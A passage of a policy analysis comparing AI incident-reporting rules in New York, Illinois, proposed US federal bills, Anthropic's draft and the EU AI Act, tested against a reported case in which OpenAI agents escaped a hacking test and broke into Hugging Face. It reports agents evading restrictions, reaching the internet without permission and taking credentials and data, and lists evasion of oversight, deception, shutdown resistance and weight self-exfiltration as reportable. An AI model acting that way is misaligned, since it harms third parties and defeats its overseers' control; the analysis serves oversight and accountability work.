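New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a reportable incident almost word for word, so their laws probably wouldn't have required a report of the Hugging Face intrusion either. Both states set a shorter reporting deadline than California, and Illinois adds yearly audits. Two of the bills before Congress would change the definition, and both would have required OpenAI to report the intrusion. No agency or court has applied any of these texts to the intrusion, so the conclusions here are interpretations of the wording.

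### New York: the same incidents, a shorter clock

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four kinds of critical safety incident as SB 53 and the same computing and revenue limits. As in California, deception is the only category under which a lawyer could argue that OpenAI had to report.

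California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident. New York gives them 72 hours, either from a "determination" that an incident has occurred or from learning enough facts to support a reasonable belief that it has. The Act does not specify which starting point prevails. Because a reasonable belief usually comes first, a developer might try to delay reporting until its lawyers make a formal determination, which the reasonable-belief test is meant to prevent.

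OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July. If the intrusion had been reportable and OpenAI had first believed that day that an incident had occurred, its report would have been due on 23 July in New York and on 4 August in California. New York's form covers the same four items as California's.

The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Large developers pay for the office. Before developing or operating a frontier model in New York, they must file a statement with the office that names their main owners and three contacts.

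Unlike Cal OES, the office can make rules, and the Act allows it to consider additional reporting requirements. It could plausibly require a brief notice whenever a model escapes from a test, though a developer might argue in court that the office was rewriting the legislature's definition. The office may also share reports with "other governmental entities", which the Act does not define, so it could arguably warn a foreign agency such as Services Australia. California's law lists only state and federal bodies as recipients. The public cannot obtain the reports under New York's public records law.

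Only large developers face fines for failing to report, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The version the legislature first passed allowed fines of up to $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

### Illinois: reports to the attorney general, and yearly audits

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* (2026). OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face five days later. SB 315, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers the same four kinds of incident, so it probably would not have covered the intrusion either. Its 72-hour reporting deadline runs only from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which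 removes the ambiguity in New York's law. The duty to report begins on 1 January 2027, according to a summary by the government technology supplier Carahsoft.

In Illinois, a developer must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The attorney general is the only official who can sue over a missing report, and will not depend on another agency to pass reports on. The drawback is that a company that reports honestly sends its report directly to the official who can sue it, and SB 315 offers no safe harbour in return.

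The audits are new in American law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has followed its published safety framework and the Act's transparency rules. The developer must give the auditor access to all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted documents.

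The audit does not directly cover the section on incident reports. But the company's framework must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the company must follow it, so an auditor has a reason to read old alerts and ask how staff classified them. At OpenAI, an auditor might have found the on-call notes of 27 June this way, although a yearly audit could easily have come months too late to prevent anything. The developer may also forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes, and the state receives a redacted report.

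Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. This could rule out a pairing like Anthropic and Accenture, which run a joint business group, depending on how Illinois interprets "financial interest".

SB 315 also amends the state's general whistleblower law to bar employers from retaliating against any employee who discloses a violation of SB 315 in good faith. Because the new clause does not specify who must receive the disclosure, it might protect an employee who tells an outside evaluator such as METR. SB 53 does not protect such an employee. The Illinois protection would still require a violation, and a company's silence about an incident like Hugging Face's would probably not be one.

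### Moran's bill: reporting what a model tries to do

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, drafted a much broader reporting duty before the intrusion. His bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), is dated 23 June. It would give the secretary of commerce 180 days to decide which models and developers could pose significant risks to national security or public safety, and the duty would cover only those. The bill does not set a computing threshold.

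The bill lists six kinds of reportable activity, and the secretary could add more by regulation:

- behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators, get round safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems
- theft of model weights, a credible attempt at it, or a model's attempt to copy out its own weights
- capabilities that could seriously help attacks on important software or infrastructure
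- evidence that a model can, unprompted, greatly speed up AI research, with serious implications for security
- capabilities that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- near misses in which only luck, or somebody other than the developer, prevented one of the above from posing a serious risk

The last item is an unusually good attempt to define a near miss. Developers don't have to report an event that their own safeguards stopped, but they do have to report one that got past those safeguards and that an outsider happened to stop. By this test, the wrong label caught at the counter in the opening pharmacy example would be reportable because the supplier played no part in catching it, although a single pharmacy's error would not threaten national security.

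A developer would have to report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that reportable activity has occurred. If there is an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, the secretary would have to require a faster report. The developer would also have to give the date it discovered the information, so officials could check whether the report was late. California, New York and Illinois do not require this date. Developers would have to send supplements as they learned more, whereas amendments are optional under the state laws.

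The secretary would then have to inform ten members of Congress: the Speaker, three party leaders and the chairs of six committees. For a report that involves imminent or continuing serious harm, the deadline would be 48 hours after the secretary receives it. Read literally, a separate 30-day deadline applies only to supplements. This looks like a drafting error, because under that reading an ordinary first report might never reach Congress.

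The Hugging Face intrusion easily fits the first item, since the agents got round OpenAI's restrictions and entered systems without permission. OpenAI could point to the exception for behaviour that a test was designed to elicit, because it was testing hacking. But the exception applies only if the test alone elicited the behaviour, the model is not in commercial use, and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act once deployed. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking inside an isolated environment and had not asked the agents to leave it. One of the two models was also already on the market.

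The bigger difference concerns late May, when an internal team at OpenAI saw agents reach the internet without permission. Those events also fit the first item. If the team's knowledge counted as the company's, OpenAI's report would have been due in the first week of June, over a month before the break-in. OpenAI would have had to file another report by 4 July for the alert of 27 June.

Such a low threshold would produce many reports. The first item applies even when there is no harm or serious risk of it, and models in training may constantly try to get around restrictions. The bill directs the secretary to avoid undue burden but also requires "a detailed description" of each event. The duty would be more workable if regulations let developers group similar events and describe only the worst in detail.

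### A safe harbour with a price

Moran's bill does the most to remove a company's reasons for not reporting incidents. Nobody could use a report, or material created solely to prepare it, as evidence against the developer in court. The public could not obtain the report through records requests, and submitting it would not waive lawyer-client confidentiality. Victims could still sue using information they obtained another way.

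The bill would also bar federal, state and local governments from using the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, though they could use it to respond to a danger or enforce the reporting duty. This restriction is a serious drawback, because an official who learned from a report that a company's test environments were badly built could act against the immediate risk but might have to find independent evidence before imposing a lasting rule on that company.

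In exchange, the Department of Commerce would be able to inspect records, take sworn testimony, issue subpoenas and investigate abroad where the law allows. These powers would cover OpenAI's messages from late May. None of the state laws gives the office that receives reports comparable powers over incidents.

### The FRONTIER Act: loss of control without an injury

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the intrusion. The bill went to two House committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that it grew out of an earlier, broader draft by the same two members, the Great American AI Act.

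The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the state laws' four kinds of critical safety incident but drops the injury requirement from two of them. Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights would be reportable, and so would "loss of control of such model". The other two kinds, catastrophic harm and deception, stay much as they are in the state laws.

That small cut would probably have made the Hugging Face intrusion reportable, since OpenAI did lose control of its agents in the everyday sense. OpenAI would have had to report it by 23 July, 72 hours after forming a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. The events of late May might also have been reportable.

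However, the bill does not define loss of control. A developer might argue that it never lost control of a model it could switch off, or that an agent that briefly visited a forbidden website had merely made a mistake. OpenAI classified the takeover of its own server on 5 July as an ordinary security problem, and it could have done the same under this bill. Moran's text gives developers less discretion over how to classify an incident, because it describes behaviour an engineer can see in a log.

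Reports would go to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive copies. After an incident, the under secretary could order an extra outside assessment of the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Even without an incident, these companies would have to retain a licensed verification organisation and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems.

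The penalties in the federal bills grow with each day of delay. OpenAI first recorded the Medicare breach on 12 August and notified Services Australia on 10 September. If a company took that long to report a reportable breach under the FRONTIER Act, it would be 26 days late and could face a penalty of up to $26 million (26 × $1 million). Under Moran's bill, it would be 22 days late and could face up to $44 million (22 × $2 million). In New York and Illinois, the penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, however late the report is.

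In November, Trahan was rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that largely builds its own successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

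### When the evaluator has to report

Anthropic has written a bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require developers to report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce. The law firm's summary gives no deadline for those reports. It also doesn't define "major", so it is unclear whether the Hugging Face intrusion would count.

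The draft would also require outside evaluators to register with the department, review each covered developer regularly and report any "imminent enumerated risk" within 72 hours. Similarly, under the FRONTIER Act, a verification organisation that finds an imminent catastrophic risk at one of the largest developers must refer it to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours of its determination.

Either bill would require an evaluator to report a qualifying danger to the government, even if its client disagreed. That would give the government a second source inside the company. The evaluators that OpenAI engaged in November have no such duty.

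The evaluators' duty would seldom apply, though, because the FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk by the same casualty and damage thresholds as the state laws. An evaluator who had seen agents trading messages at OpenAI in May would hardly have considered that an imminent catastrophe. The evaluator's duty would therefore have been narrower than the developer's, even though an evaluator has fewer reasons to ignore an incident. It would be better to require evaluators to report any incident that the developer was required to report but had not.

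The two bills also differ on what the government may do with a warning. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could order a company to suspend work on a model, and the company could then challenge the order. Anthropic's draft would require the department to persuade a federal judge first. That step would protect companies from hasty or politically motivated orders, but it would also delay officials when they most need to act quickly.

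### A regime in three phases

Alejandro Ortega proposed the most demanding design in 2025, before any of these bills. He wanted a legal regime for AI incidents that threaten national security, modelled on American rules for civil nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biological research. In the first phase, a company would have to write a "national security case" before deploying a frontier system. In the second, it would notify a government agency of incidents. In the third, the agency would help change the company's safety and security procedures to prevent a repeat.

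Ortega goes furthest beyond the reporting bills in the last phase, where he would have the government use what it learned to change how the company works. Moran's bill forbids officials from using information in a developer's reports to regulate that developer. Ortega's approach makes better use of each report, but companies would probably be more willing to file under Moran's.

Ortega designed his regime for deployed systems. It might have covered GPT-5.6 Sol, but it could have excluded the prototype that did most of the work at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release that prototype. Extra obligations would not have made up for that gap.

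### The five texts side by side

The table covers the two state laws, the two House bills as drafted in June and July, and Anthropic's draft as far as Baker Botts describes it.

| | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered firms | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; fines only above $500 million in revenue | Same as New York | Developers that the secretary of commerce designates | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | In its June framework: developers of very large models with over $500 million a year from AI or over $1 billion a year in AI research |
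| Threshold | SB 53's four kinds of incident | Same as New York | Evasion of control, weight theft, dangerous capabilities, lucky escapes | As in the states, but weight theft and loss of control need no injury | "Major" safety incidents |
| Clock | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief; less if serious harm is imminent or continuing | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Unknown for developers; 72 hours for evaluators |
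| Recipient | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Secretary of commerce, who informs Congress | Under secretary of commerce; state attorneys general who opt in | Department of Commerce |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from records requests | Exempt from records requests | Exempt from records requests; barred as evidence against the developer | Only staff with a need to know | Unknown |
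| Maximum sanction | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Same as New York | $2 million per day | $1 million per day | Unknown |
| Effect on state law | Office may accept an equivalent federal rule | State accepts an equivalent federal rule if it includes audits | No preemption clause | Displaces state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports | Overrides some state laws |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Reporting from 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 | Draft of 23 June; no later action known | In committee; Trahan is redrafting it | Private draft |
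| Hugging Face reportable? (reading of the text, not an official finding) | Probably not | Probably not | Yes | Probably, as loss of control | Unclear |

### One national rule or a common minimum

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the July version of the FRONTIER Act would preempt, or displace, some state AI laws. States could not impose new obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The summary names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as targets. States would keep their general laws, their laws protecting minors and their rules on how businesses and people use AI.

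The sponsors want to avoid what the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte calls a "patchwork of state regulations". For incident reporting, that patchwork is still quite small. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as following one template. From January, a developer with a reportable incident will have to notify four offices in three states, by two deadlines. The forms require the same information, so one short text should work for all of them.

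Each state can also avoid the duplication by accepting a federal reporting rule at least equivalent to its own. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would require the federal rule to include audits. Congress could therefore give companies a single reporting procedure without banning state laws.

Supporters of preemption can reply that this convenience may not last. New York's office can write new rules, OpenAI has asked California to widen its law, and other states may pass different laws. A developer trains one model for the whole country and cannot easily run its safety team under fifty sets of rules. There is also a practical case for sending reports to a federal agency, since an incident may involve foreign victims or national secrets that a state emergency office is badly placed to handle.

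On incident reporting alone, the July bill is tougher than the state laws it would replace. Compared with California's SB 53, it would set a shorter reporting deadline, and its definition of an incident would cover escapes that injure no one. The danger is that it would also prevent states from setting stricter rules. The bill doesn't define loss of control, and if companies exploited that gap, only Congress could close it. SB 53's weakness became public within eight months because the law was in force and a real case tested it. A federal rule will probably have flaws that show up in the same way.

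Trahan's redraft would preempt only less stringent state laws, according to the Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. The federal rule would become a minimum. SB 53's incident rules might disappear under either version, because they are weaker than the bill's, but under the redraft California could replace them with something stricter. Companies would lose the certainty of one rule, but that seems acceptable while nobody knows which reporting threshold works, provided the states keep to a common form.

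The White House has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. When Hochul first signed the RAISE Act, IAPP noted a recent executive order that sought to do this through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. New York and Illinois went ahead with their laws despite the order.

### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reported that the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. If the bill lapses, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

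The Democrats' new majorities are too small to legislate alone. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber. If every member votes, that is 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate, which leaves the Democrats 31 and 11 short. Trahan can probably get a version through the House without Obernolte, but making it law would take Republican votes in the Senate and either Trump's acceptance or enough Republicans in both chambers to override his veto.

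Republican support for some reporting duty is quite plausible. Moran co-chairs the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen House members, with two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer. The co-chairs want the caucus to help assess what caused an AI incident and to inform Congress's response. The caucus would still depend on its members' contacts for information unless a law required developers to provide it.

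Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, has published a framework that would have developers promptly report material incidents. It lists loss of control over agents, dangerous hacking abilities, failures of critical safeguards and unsafe recursive self-improvement. This is closer to Moran's list than to the states' definition, so it may be easier to compromise on what to report than on preemption. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, will enter the House in January, and his agenda includes federal safety requirements and protection for whistleblowers.

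Other proposals could discourage reporting if Congress passed them on their own. Crowell & Moring list Trahan's CLAIM Act and a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, which would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent hacking, but it also means that an honest report could lead to a costly lawsuit. Pairing these bills with a safe harbour like Moran's would reduce that conflict, as long as victims could still use evidence they had found independently.

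## The European Union: two reporting duties and the power to demand documents

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. This requirement is in force, while the US Congress has not yet passed a reporting rule for AI incidents. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office. The Commission can also demand documents from a developer that has not reported an incident. California, New York and Illinois did not give this power to the offices that receive their incident reports.

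### Why there are two duties

The Commission drafted the AI Act in 2021 to regulate uses of AI, so that a system for screening job applicants would face strict rules and a spam filter would not. Lawmakers later added separate rules for general-purpose models, because no single use determines their risks (Uuk, 2026, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*). Each set of rules has its own duty to report serious incidents.

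| | Article 55 | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment software |
| Who receives the report | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened |
| Reporting clock | "Without undue delay" | At most 15 days from awareness, and less for some harms |
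| Applies from | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

A provider is, roughly, the company that puts a model or system on the market under its own name. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of the one in the American state laws, and the Act has no revenue test, so Article 55 can apply to more companies. It also applies to companies from outside the EU, which must appoint a representative in the EU.

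Models already on the market when Article 55 took effect have a transition period (Arab 48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). The duty already applied to newer models when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the Commission could not enforce it until three weeks later.

Article 73 was due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to two new dates, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Article 73 presumably starts on the same dates, since a company can hardly report as the provider of a high-risk system before the rules defining such systems apply.

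### What counts as serious

Both duties use the definition in Article 3(49). A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
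- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition is broader than SB 53's because one death is enough, the Act sets no minimum sum for damage, and discrimination can count as well as physical harm. But it still requires harm, so a developer need not report a near miss.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad criticism from industry that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined, which makes it hard for companies to build procedures around them. A company can reasonably ask how much damage counts as "serious", or how long a chain of indirect causes can be.

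### The draft guidance on Article 73

In September 2025, the Commission published draft guidance on serious AI incidents and a standard reporting form (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The guidance is for high-risk systems, but it interprets a definition that Article 55 also uses, so developers of general-purpose models can learn from it too.

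The draft gives indirect causation a broad meaning. In one of its examples, an AI system analyses a medical image incorrectly, a doctor relies on the result, and the wrong diagnosis or treatment harms the patient. The provider would have to report this even though the doctor made the final decision. By the same reasoning, the supplier of the pharmacy software in the opening example would have to report the incident even if the pharmacist should have caught the wrong label, provided that the software was high-risk and the patient was seriously harmed.

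It seems right that human error does not cancel the reporting duty. People usually act on a system's output before it leads to an injury, so authorities would hear about very few incidents if those people's mistakes exempted the provider. The drawback is that the provider has to find out what happened in a hospital it does not run.

Violations of rights are harder to handle because it is unclear when the provider becomes "aware" of them and the 15 days for reporting begin. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) describes the draft's examples, which involve recruitment, credit scoring and biometric systems. A rejected applicant seldom knows that software was the reason, and the provider may see the pattern only after comparing thousands of decisions.

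Companies also worried about having to report one event several times, and the Commission asked specifically for comments on overlaps with other reporting laws. The Act reduces the overlap for providers of certain high-risk systems. If they already have an equivalent duty under another EU law, Article 73 requires them to report only infringements of fundamental rights.

*AIAL's comments for Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions Draft Guidance* (Pandit, 2025) is the response from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. Pandit has since argued that the EU lacks clear accountability after a developer sells its tools. If a model then hacks a website, he told AFP, "we don't know" who is ultimately responsible (*EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, AFP report in The New Indian Express).

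The consultation closed on 7 November 2025, and the Commission expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026, according to Latham & Watkins. No final version appears to be public, and the Omnibus has made the guidance less urgent.

### Deadlines in the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines in days, which Article 55 does not. Independent experts drafted the voluntary code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Under the code's safety and security chapter, the deadline for the first report depends on the type of harm, according to act legal's summary, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

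| Harm | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying out of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. The company must report if it reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm, without waiting for proof.

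The first report must cover seven points:

- when the incident began and ended
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- which model was involved
- the evidence of the model's involvement
- what the company has done or plans to do in response
- what it recommends that the authorities do

Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of resolution. It adds an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns the company detected while monitoring the model, including data on near misses. The company may combine similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest.

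This is close to the phased approach that Wei and Heim recommend, and it calls for much more than SB 53's form. The Code also captures some information about near misses, but only after one of them has become a serious incident.

The weakest part is finding incidents. The Code asks signatories to consider reviewing outside sources such as police reports, the press and research papers, and to make it easy for users and others to report problems. Neither method would have found the Medicare breach, because nobody outside OpenAI had noticed it.

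OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral are among the signatories. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that does not sign is still bound by Article 55 and must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Its disadvantage is that it must work out for itself what "without undue delay" requires.

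### Hugging Face under the definition and the Code

The AI Office has published no ruling on whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion, so what follows is a reading of the texts.

The intrusion injured nobody and did not irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure, so the remaining questions are whether it seriously harmed property or infringed fundamental rights. The agents took credentials and some internal data, and Hugging Face had to investigate and repair its systems, but the Act does not specify how much harm counts as "serious harm to property". The fundamental rights argument would rest on data protection, which EU law treats as a fundamental right, and would depend on whether the stolen material identified people.

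The Code fits better because it lists a cyberattack as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, but the Act's definition has no such category. A company could argue that the five-day deadline applies only to breaches that also cause one of the four harms in the Act. Alternatively, the Code's drafters may have considered a serious breach harmful enough in itself. The second reading seems more natural, since the drafters are unlikely to have created a separate deadline for incidents that nobody had to report, but the Code cannot change the Act.

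OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July. On the second reading, its first report was due on 25 July, two days after New York's deadline and ten days before California's. Officials told Reuters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their incidents before the public knew, according to a report carried by The Indian Express as *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. At least one authority therefore heard from OpenAI by 21 July, though this may have been an informal briefing rather than the report that the Code requires. The date of the formal report is not public.

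The follow-up reports could have been more valuable than the first. If OpenAI sent its first report on 25 July and the incident was still unresolved, an update was due by 22 August, four days before OpenAI published its account of the missed warnings. If the incident counted as resolved on 20 July, a final report covering the root cause and related near misses was due by 18 September. OpenAI would have had a strong reason to include the events of late May, which nobody had to report when they happened.

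OpenAI seems to interpret the duty narrowly. The company did not report that its agents had targeted the software registry RubyGems in May, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI says its agents used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

It is less clear whether OpenAI reported the episode on the German wiki, where four security researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents between 11 May and 2 July. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) says that when journalists asked about the episode in September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report but would not say when. Later that month, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki case. Regnier may have meant the report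 on Hugging Face, in which case the two accounts are consistent.

### Does the Act cover a model under test?

Most of the agents at Hugging Face ran on a prototype that OpenAI never intended to sell. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A separate clause excludes research and testing before a model's release, except testing in real-world conditions.

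A legal commentary published on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), concludes from these definitions that the duties for general-purpose models, including incident reporting, begin only when a company places a model on the EU market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also say that the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development.

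The Commission disagrees. An official told journalists that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). Regnier went slightly further and told AFP that the Commission could enforce the Act "starting from the testing phase" after such a loss of control.

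The research exclusion depends on whether the company has placed the model on the market, and an escape does not easily count as doing so. Under this reading, the Commission would be asking a court to accept that a model's own actions change its legal status. The argument for the reading is that an agent that breaks into another company's servers is no longer confined to a laboratory, and that the agents had arguably moved the test into real-world conditions.

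The strongest argument that OpenAI had to report the intrusion is probably its use of GPT-5.6 Sol. That model was already a commercial product, so the exclusions for work before release do not obviously apply to it, even in an internal test. It accounted for only a small share of the activity, but Article 55 sets no minimum share. The argument assumes that the harm was serious enough and that OpenAI offered the model in the EU.

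The next incident might involve only an unreleased model. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Lawmakers could remove the doubt by explicitly requiring developers to report incidents involving models under internal testing, as California did for incidents from internal use. Until then, the Commission's position lets it claim authority only after an escape has affected the EU, which is too late to require better containment during the test.

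Officials preparing a case could also argue that the incidents count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Developers must address the risks of cyber offence and loss of control, so this argument would focus on what OpenAI should have foreseen. The Commission would not have to prove that OpenAI filed a report late, but it would still have to overcome the exemption for research.

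### Powers that do not depend on a report

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate a developer of general-purpose models whether or not the developer has reported anything. Under Article 91 it can request documents and other information that show whether the company complies. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also order a company to reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw a model.

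Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. A company that refuses a request, gives misleading answers or blocks an evaluation can be fined for that alone, as Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web. The Commission could therefore fine a company for a false answer about an incident without first proving that the incident met the definition in Article 3(49).

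The Commission can use these powers to ask a developer how many times its agents have escaped, but it may not be able to check the answer. Anthropic took months to let the EU test its Mythos model, after American export control orders, and an EU official conceded to AFP that this could happen again. If the Act does not cover unreleased models, the Commission may also have no right to evaluate the prototype that attacked Hugging Face.

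Staffing is another constraint. The AI Office has about 125 employees, which Benifei considers far too few, but the Commission has appointed a scientific panel of 60 experts to advise the office.

The AI Office also has a whistleblower tool that lets engineers, contractors and others who work with a provider send information and answer follow-up questions anonymously, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Contractors who run hacking tests could use it, although SB 53 does not protect them. Victims have fewer options. The general complaints tool does not cover the duties for general-purpose models, and only companies that build on the model in question can use the separate channel for complaints about those duties. Article 55 also does not require developers to warn victims.

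### What the AI Office has received and done

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. According to Mondaq, questions about safety and security went to some developers of the most advanced models, while questions about training data and copyright went to more than 30 companies. News reports often merge the two groups. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the safety questions covered outside evaluation, monitoring of models in use, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

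OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents. Constantin, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies requests for information. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* notes that it is not public whether these were simple requests or formal decisions.

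In early November Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions the previous Friday. The office asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models had caused them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Bloomberg dates the questions about the incidents to October, so there may have been two rounds.

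Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still had no overall picture, because the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing and because the Commission has learned of some cases from the press. In the cases it learned of from the press, the companies may have failed to notice the incident, to classify it as reportable, or to report it. The Commission needs their internal records to find out which.

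The Commission has not published a count of the reports it has received. By early December it had found no breach of the Act and fined nobody over the incidents. Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month, or possibly in January. Asked about this, a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the companies' answers.

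## Robotaxis and aviation: reporting regimes that already operate

The European Commission has had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents their agents caused. American road safety officials have routinely received similar information about self-driving cars since 2021, because the companies must report crashes within days. American aviation has a much older system in which pilots and other staff voluntarily report their own mistakes to an agency that cannot punish them. Both systems have operated long enough for their weaknesses to be visible.

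### Which crashes companies must report

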